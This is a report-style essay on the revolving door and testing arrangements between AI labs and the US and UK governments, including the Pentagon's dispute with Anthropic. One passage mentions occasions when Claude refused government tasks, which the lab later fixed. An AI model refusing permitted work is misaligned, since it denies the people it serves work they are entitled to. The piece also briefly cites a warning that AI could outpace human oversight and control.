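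One day is too short for a careful test, though. The scientists used the models on unclassified work, so they couldn't ask the most sensitive questions. They gave feedback to the companies and the laboratories. Energy Secretary Chris Wright attended at Oak Ridge with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, so a cabinet member saw some of the testing firsthand. But he was also promoting AI, and the public accounts don't link the scientists' ratings to any safety decision.

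President Trump set up a much larger programme, the Genesis Mission, by executive order in November 2025. He told the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers and scientific data in a single platform and use AI to speed up discovery. In December the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

These agreements let the government compare several companies. If a national laboratory gives the same fusion or materials problem to Claude, GPT and Gemini, it can see which company's claims are exaggerated without taking any company's word for it. But the agreements were memoranda of understanding, which usually state the parties' intentions and leave the details to later contracts. The order was mainly about producing science and didn't require the companies to tell the government about dangerous abilities. The announcements don't describe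 any procedure for passing such findings to AI policymakers.

In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, set up a taskforce on national security risks that included the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, along with the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. The taskforce gave weapons scientists a more direct way to get test results to CAISI's own testers. Its findings aren't public, so it is unclear how often this happened.

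### Technology executives in the Army Reserve

On 13 June 2025 the Army swore in four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, in a unit called Detachment 201. One was Kevin Weil, OpenAI's product chief, who had demonstrated Deep Research to politicians that January. The others were Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, and Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research.

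The Army wanted the executives' advice on adopting new technology. Army officers normally need at least a Secret clearance, so the executives could discuss problems that the Army couldn't share with a visiting salesman. Commanders could also consult them repeatedly over months and learn how far to trust their judgment. But Weil still had to keep information about OpenAI's unreleased models confidential, and he couldn't share the Army's secrets with his OpenAI colleagues. The detachment was therefore better suited to general advice than to warnings about a particular model.

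Critics saw a conflict of interest because all four worked in an industry that sells to the military. Three days after the ceremony, the Pentagon announced a contract with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. The bidding must have begun well before Weil became an officer, and there is no public evidence that he influenced it. But the timing made it harder to convince outsiders that the contract and his commission were unrelated.

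The Army replied that it would keep the four away from projects that could benefit them or their companies, and from information that would give them an advantage. Federal law also makes it a crime for an officer to take part in a particular matter, such as a contract, that affects his own or his employer's finances. These rules are a good safeguard against an officer steering a contract to his employer, but they help less with general advice. An executive who has never seen a contract can still persuade a general that the Army needs more of what his company sells, perhaps because the executive sincerely believes it.

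Supporters can fairly say that the Army would struggle to hire such people full time, and that Pentagon officials already hear from the same companies' salespeople. An officer at least has legal duties to the government, and everyone knows who employs him. Publishing the subjects the four advised on would answer much of the remaining criticism without revealing secrets.

### Former security officials on the labs' boards and councils

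Labs have also recruited former security officials as directors and advisers. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board and its safety and security committee in June 2024. Anthropic set up an advisory council on national security in August 2025. Its members include David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA; Patrick Shanahan, who was acting defense secretary in Trump's first term; and two former heads of NNSA, Lisa Gordon-Hagerty and Jill Hruby.

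Former officials don't keep their access to classified information when they leave government. Nakasone can't read current intelligence just because he used to run the National Security Agency, and he can't tell OpenAI's engineers what he remembers if it is still classified. But he can tell the company which office would take a finding seriously and how officials are likely to react.

Edward Snowden, who leaked details of the NSA's surveillance in 2013, called Nakasone's appointment a betrayal of the public. He feared that a company holding so many private conversations was becoming too close to a spy agency. OpenAI said it wanted Nakasone's help in protecting its systems from increasingly skilled attackers, which is plausible because foreign states would like to steal its models. Both explanations could be true, and outsiders can't check what directors discuss.

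Hruby led NNSA while it was testing Claude and joined Anthropic's council seven months after leaving office. Her experience makes her unusually useful to the company, and nothing public suggests that she softened a result. But officials who hope for a similar position may be reluctant to give a lab bad news, even if nobody ever offers them anything. The best protection is for several people to sign off on a test, including career scientists who have no plans to leave.

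The council had limited influence when Anthropic most needed it. Six months after the council's creation, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, even though one of the council's members had run the Pentagon.

### Anthropic's laboratory work after February 2026

Trump's February ban on Anthropic arose from a dispute over military uses of Claude, but it also affected civilian scientists. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reported that Claude was then available across Lawrence Livermore, which employs nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers, and at Lawrence Berkeley. Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise* had presented the company's work at Livermore as a blueprint for other laboratories.

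*Can your lab still use Claude?* (Buntz, 2026) reported on 2 March that federally funded laboratories didn't know whether they could keep using Claude. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). That presumably covered the nuclear tests and the classifier, though the spokesperson mentioned neither. As late as April, the government had issued no general instructions for carrying out the president's post, according to Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

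The courts then removed most of the legal obstacles outside the Pentagon. Lin's order of 26 March (Lin, 2026) took effect after seven days and restored the position that existed before Trump's post, though agencies could still drop Anthropic by lawful means. Her final ruling in August also covered orders by eight other agencies to stop using the company's products. MeriTalk lists the Energy Department among the eight, so the department had gone beyond the review it announced in March.

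Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) explains that the appeals court's September ruling against Anthropic applies only to Defense Department work. NNSA could therefore keep testing Claude. But Livermore and the other weapons laboratories also do research for the Pentagon, and would probably have to keep Claude out of that work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warned in November that contractors relying on Anthropic's models still faced legal risk and disruption.

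No public account shows whether NNSA interrupted its nuclear-risk tests of Anthropic's models in March or, if it did, when it resumed them. This matters more than whether scientists at Livermore lost a useful tool, because they could switch to another company's model. If the tests stopped while Anthropic kept releasing models, neither the company nor the government would have had a good way to tell whether the new models were more dangerous.

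### Anthropic's clearances and classified work

Anthropic said in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed on 9 March, that the Pentagon still maintained the company's facility clearance and its employees' personal clearances after the ban. It argued that the government couldn't have granted these if it thought the company was a supply chain risk. One possible answer is that clearances concern whether a company can keep secrets, while the designation concerned whether Anthropic might change its product or make it refuse orders. Even so, it is odd for the same department to trust a company with classified information while warning everyone else not to use its software.

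Claude also stayed in use on classified systems during the Pentagon's phase-out. The complaint cites a Wall Street Journal report that the military used Anthropic's tools in an attack on Iran within hours of the ban. It is not known whether Anthropic still has its facility clearance. If the company lost all its classified work, the clearance would probably lapse eventually, but the intelligence agencies' use of Mythos gave Anthropic another possible sponsor.

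The Pentagon misunderstood Claude despite years of close contact. Judge Lin found that its risk assessment rested on a "core misunderstanding about how Anthropic's technology works", according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. She wrote that the company could have "readily dispelled" the misunderstanding if anyone had asked. She also called the government's record "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In the appeals court, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment.

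The complaint cites a Pentagon official who assesses supply chain risks and told the news site Defense One that there was "no evidence" of such a risk in Anthropic's model. The official is anonymous and the complaint comes from an interested party, but the account fits what Lin found. Cleared engineers and the officials who work with them can understand a system well and still have no say in a cabinet secretary's decision about it.

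The appeals court also relied on occasions when Claude had refused government tasks, although Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that Anthropic had later fixed those problems. A government should want suppliers with access to classified work to report and fix faults, but here the faults became part of the case for blacklisting Anthropic. Other labs now have a reason to be careful about what they put in writing, which would leave officials with less to check.

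## People who move between labs and government

A government is less likely to misunderstand an AI model, as the Pentagon did with Claude, if it employs people who have built one. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI researcher who had worked at Anthropic since December 2024, to direct CAISI. He lost the job within days, while Anthropic was fighting the administration in court.

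### Collin Burns's brief appointment

The Washington Post reported that the administration pushed Burns out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. Officials asked him to resign once the White House realised where he had worked, according to MeriTalk's summary of the Post's story. The Commerce Department gave a milder account to the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department had selected another director, Chris Fall, while Burns was still in onboarding. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to "move in a different direction".

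These accounts mostly agree on the facts, since a new federal employee may well spend the first four days on onboarding. They differ mainly on the reason for Burns's departure, which the department didn't explain. The Post's explanation is more convincing. Mitchell's article originally said that Burns would leave CAISI, which suggests he had already joined, and the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* later described the director as hired and then fired within days. The White House also had a direct say in CAISI's affairs. According to a Commerce official cited in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, two White House officials were invited to help manage CAISI in about the same month.

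If the White House really did find out late, somebody had vetted Burns poorly, since his LinkedIn profile listed the Anthropic job.

Burns would have brought CAISI rare skills. He helped write MMLU, for years one of the standard tests for language models. He also led research at OpenAI on whether a weak supervisor can get reliable work out of a stronger model, which is roughly the position a government tester is in with a new system. He had just spent more than a year inside Anthropic. Officials learn more from a lab when they know which tests it has run, as Ronald Dye's model of disclosure shows, and Burns would have known a good deal about Anthropic's tests.

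The White House had political and practical reasons to object. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms, and Burns would have overseen tests of its models while agencies were deciding whether to use Mythos. OpenAI or Google might also have hesitated to give CAISI an unreleased model if its director had recently worked for a competitor. Nothing published suggests that Burns would have favoured Anthropic. He could have stayed out of decisions about the company, but he would then have had no part in CAISI's most urgent work that spring.

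Fall knew the government much better than Burns, who knew how a frontier lab trains and tests a model. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research, and most recently worked at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for federal agencies. He would probably have known whom to call at a national laboratory. He resigned after a few months.

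### Researchers who joined the testing institutes

Burns's appointment had a precedent in April 2024, when the Commerce Department made Paul Christiano head of AI safety at what was then the US AI Safety Institute. Christiano had run OpenAI's language model alignment team and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. He had then founded a research group whose testing project became METR. His job at the institute was to design and run tests for abilities that matter to national security, according to the department's announcement, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

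Christiano also had a link to Anthropic, as a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board. He stepped down to take the government post. VentureBeat reported in March 2024 that some staff at the institute's parent agency had threatened to resign over his expected appointment. They worried about his ties to effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money into reducing catastrophic risks from AI. So objections to hiring from this small circle also came from inside the agency, two years before the White House objected to Burns.

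The United Kingdom has relied on such people even more. Jade Leung, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, became chief technology officer of UK AISI and later also advised the prime minister on AI. UK AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and then led safety research at Google DeepMind. Former employees aren't always friendly to their old lab. In November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly removed Sam Altman, Irving wrote on X that Altman had lied to him on various occasions.

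The Trump administration has recruited more people from investment firms than from labs. Common Dreams lists several former staff of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz who now work in government, including Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, sits on the president's council of science advisers. The firm has invested in xAI, so it has an interest in how officials treat AI companies. Investors know a lot about the companies' finances and leaders, but few have tested a model for dangerous abilities.

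### Officials who joined the labs

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in early February 2025. Under her, the institute reached testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic (Insurance Journal, 2025). She joined Anthropic in March. Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly* gives her title there as Head of Beneficial Deployments, which isn't a lobbying job.

The Daily Beast reports that Anthropic also hired Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology and national security policy on Biden's National Security Council. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, became an adviser to the company.

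The time between leaving government and joining a lab varies greatly:

| Person | Government post | Lab | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director, US AI Safety Institute | Anthropic | About a month |
| Dean Ball | White House AI adviser under Trump | OpenAI | 11 months |
| Matt Clifford | Adviser to two British prime ministers | Anthropic | About a year |
| Rishi Sunak | British prime minister | Anthropic (as adviser) | 15 months |
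| Chris Liddell | Deputy White House chief of staff under Trump | Anthropic (on the board) | Five years |
| George Osborne | British chancellor | OpenAI | Nine years |

Ball was the main author of the administration's AI Action Plan. In July 2026 he joined OpenAI to lead a team whose subjects include the relationship between labs and governments, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Brings In Ex-Trump AI Advisor Dean Ball*. He reports to Jason Kwon, who answered the Australian parliament's questions three months later.

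Clifford was the main author of Britain's national AI plan. He now leads Anthropic's work with governments outside the United States, including Britain's. Dnews' *Περιστρεφόμενες θύρες* reports that he will keep chairing Aria, a state-funded British agency that backs high-risk research. Aria funds work on AI safety, so he would need to stay out of any Aria decision that might benefit Anthropic.

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead the expert group that advised California on frontier AI before the state passed its transparency act. According to Anthropic, in 2026 he became a trustee of its trust and then stepped down to join the company, which is now subject to the act.

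These moves became a political issue. On 1 March 2026, two days after Trump's ban on Anthropic, David Sacks wrote on X that Biden's AI staff had gone to work at Anthropic as soon as the administration ended. The post got nearly 60 million views, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign site.

Sacks exaggerated, as Pirate Wires found that most of 35 former Biden staff who had worked on AI policy had gone to universities and think tanks, though some had joined the industry. The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group that wants fewer such moves, counted 98 former senior Biden officials at AI companies and later put the number above 100. Its count is much larger partly because it covers officials from every part of government and includes large companies such as Amazon and Meta.

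### What they bring with them

Technical judgement is probably the most useful thing a researcher can bring to government. Someone who has trained a large model knows that it may score low on a dangerous task only because the testers gave it poor tools or too little time. An official without that experience might report the model as safe. This judgement stays useful longer than facts about any particular model, but it also goes out of date. A researcher who left a lab before models could work alone for hours would have to learn how to test that ability.

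People who move also know whom to call. An organisation chart shows who runs a lab's safety team, but a former colleague knows whether that person can delay a launch or must first persuade someone else. At Anthropic, Chhabra would likewise know which officials on the National Security Council usually got a president's attention. This is the least durable kind of knowledge, since it loses value whenever the contact changes jobs.

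Confidential information is the hardest to use. Burns presumably knew things about unreleased Anthropic models that officials would have liked to hear, but he would still have owed the company confidentiality. He could have used his general skill to decide what to test, but if he had chosen a test because he remembered a particular internal result, Anthropic might have complained that he was using its secrets. Nobody could easily have told whether he had relied on skill or on that result.

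Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements went beyond ordinary confidentiality by threatening some departing employees with the loss of vested shares if they criticised the company. After journalists exposed the practice, OpenAI said it would not enforce those terms. A government that hires from a lab has reason to ask which agreements a recruit has signed, because they may make it risky for the recruit to speak candidly about the lab.

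Officials who leave can carry one lab's secrets to another. Kelly's institute tested OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, and a few months later she was working for OpenAI's main competitor. There is no sign that she passed anything on, and the information would soon have lost its value. But a lab that gives testers an unreleased model has to trust both the institute and the future employers of everyone who sees the results. The US Trade Secrets Act offers some protection by making it a crime for federal employees to reveal a company's confidential business information without authority, but a lab would struggle to prove that a former official had hinted at something confidential.

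### What a personal connection is worth

In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen measured the value of a contact. They studied Washington lobbyists who had once worked for members of Congress, using the fees that American lobbyists must disclose, from 1998 to 2008. They followed the same lobbyists over time to see how their income changed when the senator they had worked for left office. Comparing well-connected lobbyists with others would have proved little, because a talented person may be good both at making friends and at lobbying. A lobbyist is just as skilled the day after a senator leaves, so a sudden fall in income should mostly reflect the lost connection.

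Lobbyists' revenue fell by about 24% when their senator left office, or roughly $180,000 a year for a typical lobbyist. The fall was immediate and lasting, and it was larger if the senator had been senior or had sat on powerful committees. Revenue also fell in the few cases where a senator left unexpectedly. The effect was smaller and less certain when a member of the House of Representatives left.

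The estimate also means about three-quarters of the revenue remained. A former Senate staff member knows more than one politician, so some of that revenue may have come from other connections, and the rest may have come from skill and knowledge.

Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi tried to separate contacts from expertise in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (2014). They counted a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had donated to that politician's campaigns, and as an expert if the lobbyist specialised in a few issues. When politicians changed committees, the lobbyists connected to them tended to follow them to the new subject. For example, a health lobbyist might start working on defence when a friendly politician moved from a health committee to a defence one. If expertise were all that mattered, the lobbyist would have kept working on health.

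Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi also found a group of experts whom even politicians of the other party listened to. But clients paid extra more consistently for connections than for expertise.

Both studies measure what clients paid, and a client can pay a lot for access that has no effect. They also concern registered congressional lobbyists, most of whom could read up on a new issue fairly quickly. Few lobbyists could learn to test a frontier model by reading about it, so expertise should be worth more in AI than these studies suggest. Neither study covers people who moved the other way, as Burns and Christiano did. Repeating the 2012 study for AI would be difficult because a scientist who briefs officials now and then usually doesn't have to register as a lobbyist, so there are no fees to track.

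The 24% figure helps explain Anthropic's hiring in 2025. Biden and his appointees had left office in January, so the former staff had already lost many of their most powerful contacts when Anthropic hired them. The company was therefore probably paying mainly for their knowledge, their remaining contacts among career officials, or their chances of returning to power with a future Democratic president. The Revolving Door Project emphasises the last.

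Political connections can also hurt a lab. O'Regan reports in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* that Anthropic's hiring of former Biden staff aggravated Trump officials who worked on AI. By June 2025 Anthropic was close to choosing a Republican for its top government relations job. On 13 February 2026 it announced that Liddell, who had served in Trump's first White House, was joining its board (Anthropic, 2026). Trump banned the company's products two weeks later. Liddell's connections didn't prevent the ban, though they may have helped in ways that outsiders can't see.

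### Do these moves weaken oversight?

Economists say an agency has been captured when it comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. One possible cause is officials' hope of a future job like Jill Hruby's on Anthropic's advisory council. Another is a shared outlook. Officials who trained at the labs may sincerely believe that the technology must advance quickly, or that the risks the labs talk about most are the most important, and may give less attention to harms such as discrimination or fraud.

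Tom Brake, a former MP who runs the British campaign group Unlock Democracy, objected to Clifford's move for a different reason. He told reporters that taking inside knowledge of such a sensitive policy to a private company soon after leaving government gives the company an enormous advantage. Competitors without a former prime ministerial adviser know less about what ministers want.

There is good evidence that future jobs can affect officials' decisions. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann studied American patent examiners. Examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. They showed much of the same leniency to other firms that might have hired them, and the patents seemed to be of lower quality.

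Ed deHaan and colleagues found more encouraging evidence in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015). Across 284 cases of misleading accounts, Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined private firms had generally been tougher, probably because winning hard cases showed their ability.

AI testers could respond to either incentive. Finding a way past a model's safeguards demonstrates a skill that labs hire for, which gives testers a reason to be tough. But the lawyers won their cases in public, whereas CAISI's findings on GPT-5.6 never became public. If a tester's results stay secret, other employers can't see them, and the lab may hold them against the tester. Publishing results would therefore improve testers' incentives as well as inform the public.

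The argument for hiring from labs anyway is that few other people know enough. Universities can rarely afford to train a model as large as the labs' best, so most people who have done it work at a handful of companies. Government can't outbid those companies. The ordinary American federal pay scale stops at just under $200,000 a year, and a leading AI researcher can earn many times that. CAISI's budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press. An institute that refused to hire former lab staff would have to rely more on what current lab staff told it, so it would still be open to industry influence.

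This reply is strong for technical testers such as Irving but much weaker for people labs hire from politics. Osborne left government before the first GPT model existed, so OpenAI probably did not hire him for his knowledge of AI.

Governments also borrow experts without fully employing them. When Buchanan entered the Biden administration in 2021, Georgetown University kept paying his salary and the government reimbursed it each month, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. His research centre at Georgetown depended almost entirely on Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. This funding is weak evidence of influence, because taxpayers covered Buchanan's salary and Moskovitz's money had passed through two organisations before it reached the centre.

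Fellowships raise a more serious concern when a foundation itself pays for someone to work in Congress. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that such fellows shouldn't work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests.

### The American rules

A new federal employee generally may not work for a year on a contract, testing agreement or other matter in which a recent former employer is a party, unless the agency authorises it. The criminal law on financial interests that applies to the Army's technology executives would also have required Burns to sell any Anthropic shares or stay out of decisions affecting their value. That law also covers decisions affecting a company with which an official is negotiating a job.

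The one-year rule covers matters that involve particular companies, so it does not apply to general policy. A researcher who has sold all shares in a lab can help write an industry-wide reporting rule the next month. The White House can also waive the criminal law on financial interests in some cases, and it gave Sacks waivers covering his investments in cryptocurrency and AI.

Three limits apply to officials after they leave:

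- They may never represent anyone before the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, that they worked on personally and substantially.
- For two years they may not do so on specific matters that were under their responsibility in their last year.
- Senior officials may not try to influence their former agency on any official matter for one year. For cabinet members and the highest-paid White House staff, the ban lasts two years and covers senior officials across the executive branch.

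Kelly could therefore join Anthropic within weeks, but she can probably never represent the company before the government on the testing agreement her institute signed with it. These rules restrict contact with officials, so a former official may usually advise colleagues behind the scenes from the first day. A lab can legally ask a new recruit which official to call and what to say, then have someone else make the call.

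Presidents have sometimes added an ethics pledge to the ordinary rules. Biden's pledge required appointees to stay out of matters involving their former employers for two years, twice the usual period. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and didn't replace it at the time.

### The British rules

Former British ministers must seek advice before taking a new job in their first two years out of office, and they may not lobby the government during that time. Former cabinet ministers normally have to wait at least three months before starting a new job. The most senior civil servants face similar limits, and most others face shorter ones or none. The rules may not cover an outside expert who advises a prime minister part-time without becoming a civil servant or political adviser.

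The committee that used to give this advice could not punish anyone who ignored it. The government abolished the committee in October 2025 and divided its work between the prime minister's ethics adviser, who handles ministers, and the Civil Service Commission, which handles officials and political advisers. Ministers who seriously break the rules can now lose their severance pay, a modest penalty for someone about to earn far more at an AI company.

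Before it was abolished, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments let Sunak advise Anthropic on condition that he did not lobby the British government for the company or use privileged information from his time in office. The lobbying ban expired in July 2026, two years after he left office. By then officials across Europe and Asia were trying to get access to Anthropic's most powerful models, and Sunak, as a paid adviser to the company, was free to lobby the ministers and civil servants he used to work with.

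## What happened to the contacts when governments changed in London and Washington

Sunak knew Anthropic long before it paid him for advice. On 24 May 2023, as prime minister, he met Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis at 10 Downing Street. Their joint statement committed the labs only in general terms to working with the government, but on 12 June Sunak announced in a speech at London Tech Week that the three labs would give Britain "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes".

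Britain has had two more prime ministers since then, and Donald Trump has succeeded Joe Biden as US president. Most of the contacts that outlasted Sunak and Biden were supported by a staff and a signed document by the time those leaders left office.

### Whether the labs kept their promise to Sunak

"Early or priority access" could mean a copy of an unreleased model or just a better account for using a released one. Sunak set no dates. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, a larger group of companies and governments agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release, but that plan was not legally binding either.

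By February 2024 the British government said its new AI Safety Institute had begun testing models before release. The Financial Times reported the same month that the labs were pressing the institute to explain which tests it would run, how long they would take and what would happen if it found a problem. In April, people close to the matter told Politico that OpenAI and Meta had not given the institute their forthcoming models. Anthropic had released Claude 3 in March without the institute testing it first. Only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to pre-release access. Anthropic's Jack Clark told Politico that pre-release testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

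The government's claim and Politico's report can both be true, because testing could begin with one cooperative lab. But only one of the three labs Sunak had named was then known to be keeping its promise. Meta had made no promise at the Downing Street meeting because it wasn't there. Besides the commercial difficulty, the labs had a practical one, since they often finish a model shortly before releasing it and a tester who needs several weeks can delay the launch.

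Anthropic gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024, a year after Sunak's speech and two weeks before he lost the general election. In that year the institute had hired people who could make use of an unreleased model. Sunak had no such team when he met the three executives, so immediate access would have been of little use to him.

### Labour and the institute

Keir Starmer's Labour Party won the election on 4 July 2024 after promising binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, said he would write the labs' voluntary agreements into law and make the institute more independent of ministers. More than two years later, the institute's model testing was still voluntary, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

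The test team continued its work through the change of government. In autumn 2024, it and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Several of the people around the team also stayed, including Ian Hogarth, an investor whom Sunak had chosen to chair the project, and Matt Clifford, who had helped Sunak prepare the Bletchley summit and wrote Labour's AI plan.

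Sunak lost the access to lab leaders he had as prime minister when he left office, and the new government dropped some of his priorities. In February 2025, three days after Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would not deal with bias or freedom of speech, and gave it a new team on criminal uses of AI. The work changed less than the new name might suggest, because the institute had concentrated on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control from the beginning.

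Labour also put more of the relationship in writing. The government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. None is legally binding, but each is with the government rather than a single minister, so later ministers can cite it. The memoranda also promote the use of the companies' products in public services. This gives ministers another reason to stay on good terms with a lab, which could create a conflict if the institute finds a serious problem in its model.

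Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. AI then seemed a "largely peripheral" issue for him, according to the Financial Times, cited in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* Kanishka Narayan, Starmer's AI minister, kept responsibility for AI and gained a seat at the cabinet table. A Politico journalist quoted in The Week called him the government's "highest-profile (only?) AI-understander" and said he had kept his good standing with the industry. If he is the only minister who understands AI, or nearly the only one, Britain's ministerial contact with the labs depends heavily on him.

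The institute's leadership has changed more than once. Geoffrey Irving had left his job as chief scientist by October 2026. Henry de Zoete, who advised the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak on AI in Downing Street, now runs the institute with Nate Burnikell under a Labour government. In Washington, by contrast, Collin Burns lost the directorship of CAISI in April because he had worked at Anthropic.

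### How Washington interrupted Britain's access

In September 2026 the institute lost early access to one of the models it most wanted to see, though there had been no dispute between London and the labs. According to a Politico story in Mint, the US National Cyber Director's office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the British testers until the US government had tested them. A senior American official said that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

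A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, Bloomberg's story in Business Standard, calls it a change of policy. De Zoete told a parliamentary committee that his institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release but had not received Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said this was because the model was available only to certain American organisations.

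Both cases could fit the policy the American official described. Altman said at the start of September that the administration had reviewed Astra, so Washington may have finished its review before the British testers got the model. If the same rule had applied in April, UK AISI would have had to wait for an American review before testing Mythos Preview, but no account of that test mentions one.

A request was probably enough to stop Anthropic. Three months earlier, the same administration had used export controls to take two of the company's models offline on the grounds that foreigners might use them, and nearly all the British institute's testers presumably count as foreigners under American law. The February 2025 memorandum couldn't protect Britain against this because it loosely bound its two parties and no one else.

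The White House reversed its ban within about three weeks. Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) relayed the news on 12 October, and Narayan confirmed it in a speech that day. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) repeats the Telegraph's account that Narayan had privately lobbied for the reversal. *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg story in NDTV Profit, reports that Narayan gave some of the credit to a recent summit with King Charles that had brought ministers and technology executives together. Private conversations between politicians therefore restored an arrangement that the institute's own staff had been unable to restore.

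Narayan was pleased with the result but told Bloomberg that a country which depends on foreign technology can't count on any such arrangement being permanent. He was confident that the institute would be able to test the latest generation of models, but he did not say that Mythos 5.1 had arrived. Neither government has published the terms, so it is unclear whether Washington still expects to go first.

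Britain responded by spending more on its institute, which it controls. The institute has over a hundred technical experts, according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), and AFP reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* that the government announced another £120 million for it on 24 October. The money will pay for better tests, but it doesn't give the institute a right of access to American companies' unreleased models.

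### The same three executives, three and a half years later

On Saturday 28 November Burnham spoke to Amodei and Hassabis, and he planned to speak to Altman within days. Sunak had met the same three men in May 2023. The labs' leaders have been more constant in this relationship than any British politician, and have had much longer to learn how governments work than each new prime minister has had to learn about AI.

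Burnham asked the two executives what they were seeing in their own research, how worried they were about the pace of progress and what governments should do, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The release doesn't give their answers. Unlike Sunak, Burnham could also get advice from the institute. Its directors wrote him a four-page letter about the risks, dated 29 November, which the government published the next day at his request (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

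In *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), Associated Press reports that Burnham told a committee of MPs that the institute thinks AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control it, though this isn't certain. The institute's warning is more useful than one from a chief executive because the institute sells no models. But it is not entirely independent of the labs, since much of what its staff know comes from models the labs chose to lend them. A frightening assessment also helps justify a larger budget for the institute.

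Burnham now chairs a new cabinet committee on AI. Committees have a secretary, papers and minutes, so the next prime minister should inherit more than Burnham did. The government also plans to pass a cybersecurity bill that would require providers of essential services, such as water and energy, to report serious attacks within 24 hours, including those by AI agents. Burnham has asked AI developers to report incidents quickly, but his request is not legally binding.

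### The American agreements that outlived Biden's order

The US AI Safety Institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024, less than five months before Biden left office. Each agreement gave the institute access to the company's major new models before and after release, and provided for joint research on how to assess and reduce risks. The institute was to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest improvements to the companies.

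Biden's executive order had helped define the institute's job. When Trump revoked it on his first day in office, the companies' reporting duties under it ended. The voluntary agreements had looked less binding in 2024 than those duties, but they survived because they didn't depend on the order and neither company withdrew.

The institute's leaders and their shared assumptions proved less durable. In 2024, the U.S. Commerce Department announced a leadership team of seven under Elizabeth Kelly. It included Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist who was to bring in civil society groups, and Mark Latonero, the head of international engagement, who was to help build a worldwide network of similar institutes. Kelly left in early February 2025. At the Paris summit a few days later, Vice President JD Vance said the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", and the American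 delegation did not include the institute's staff.

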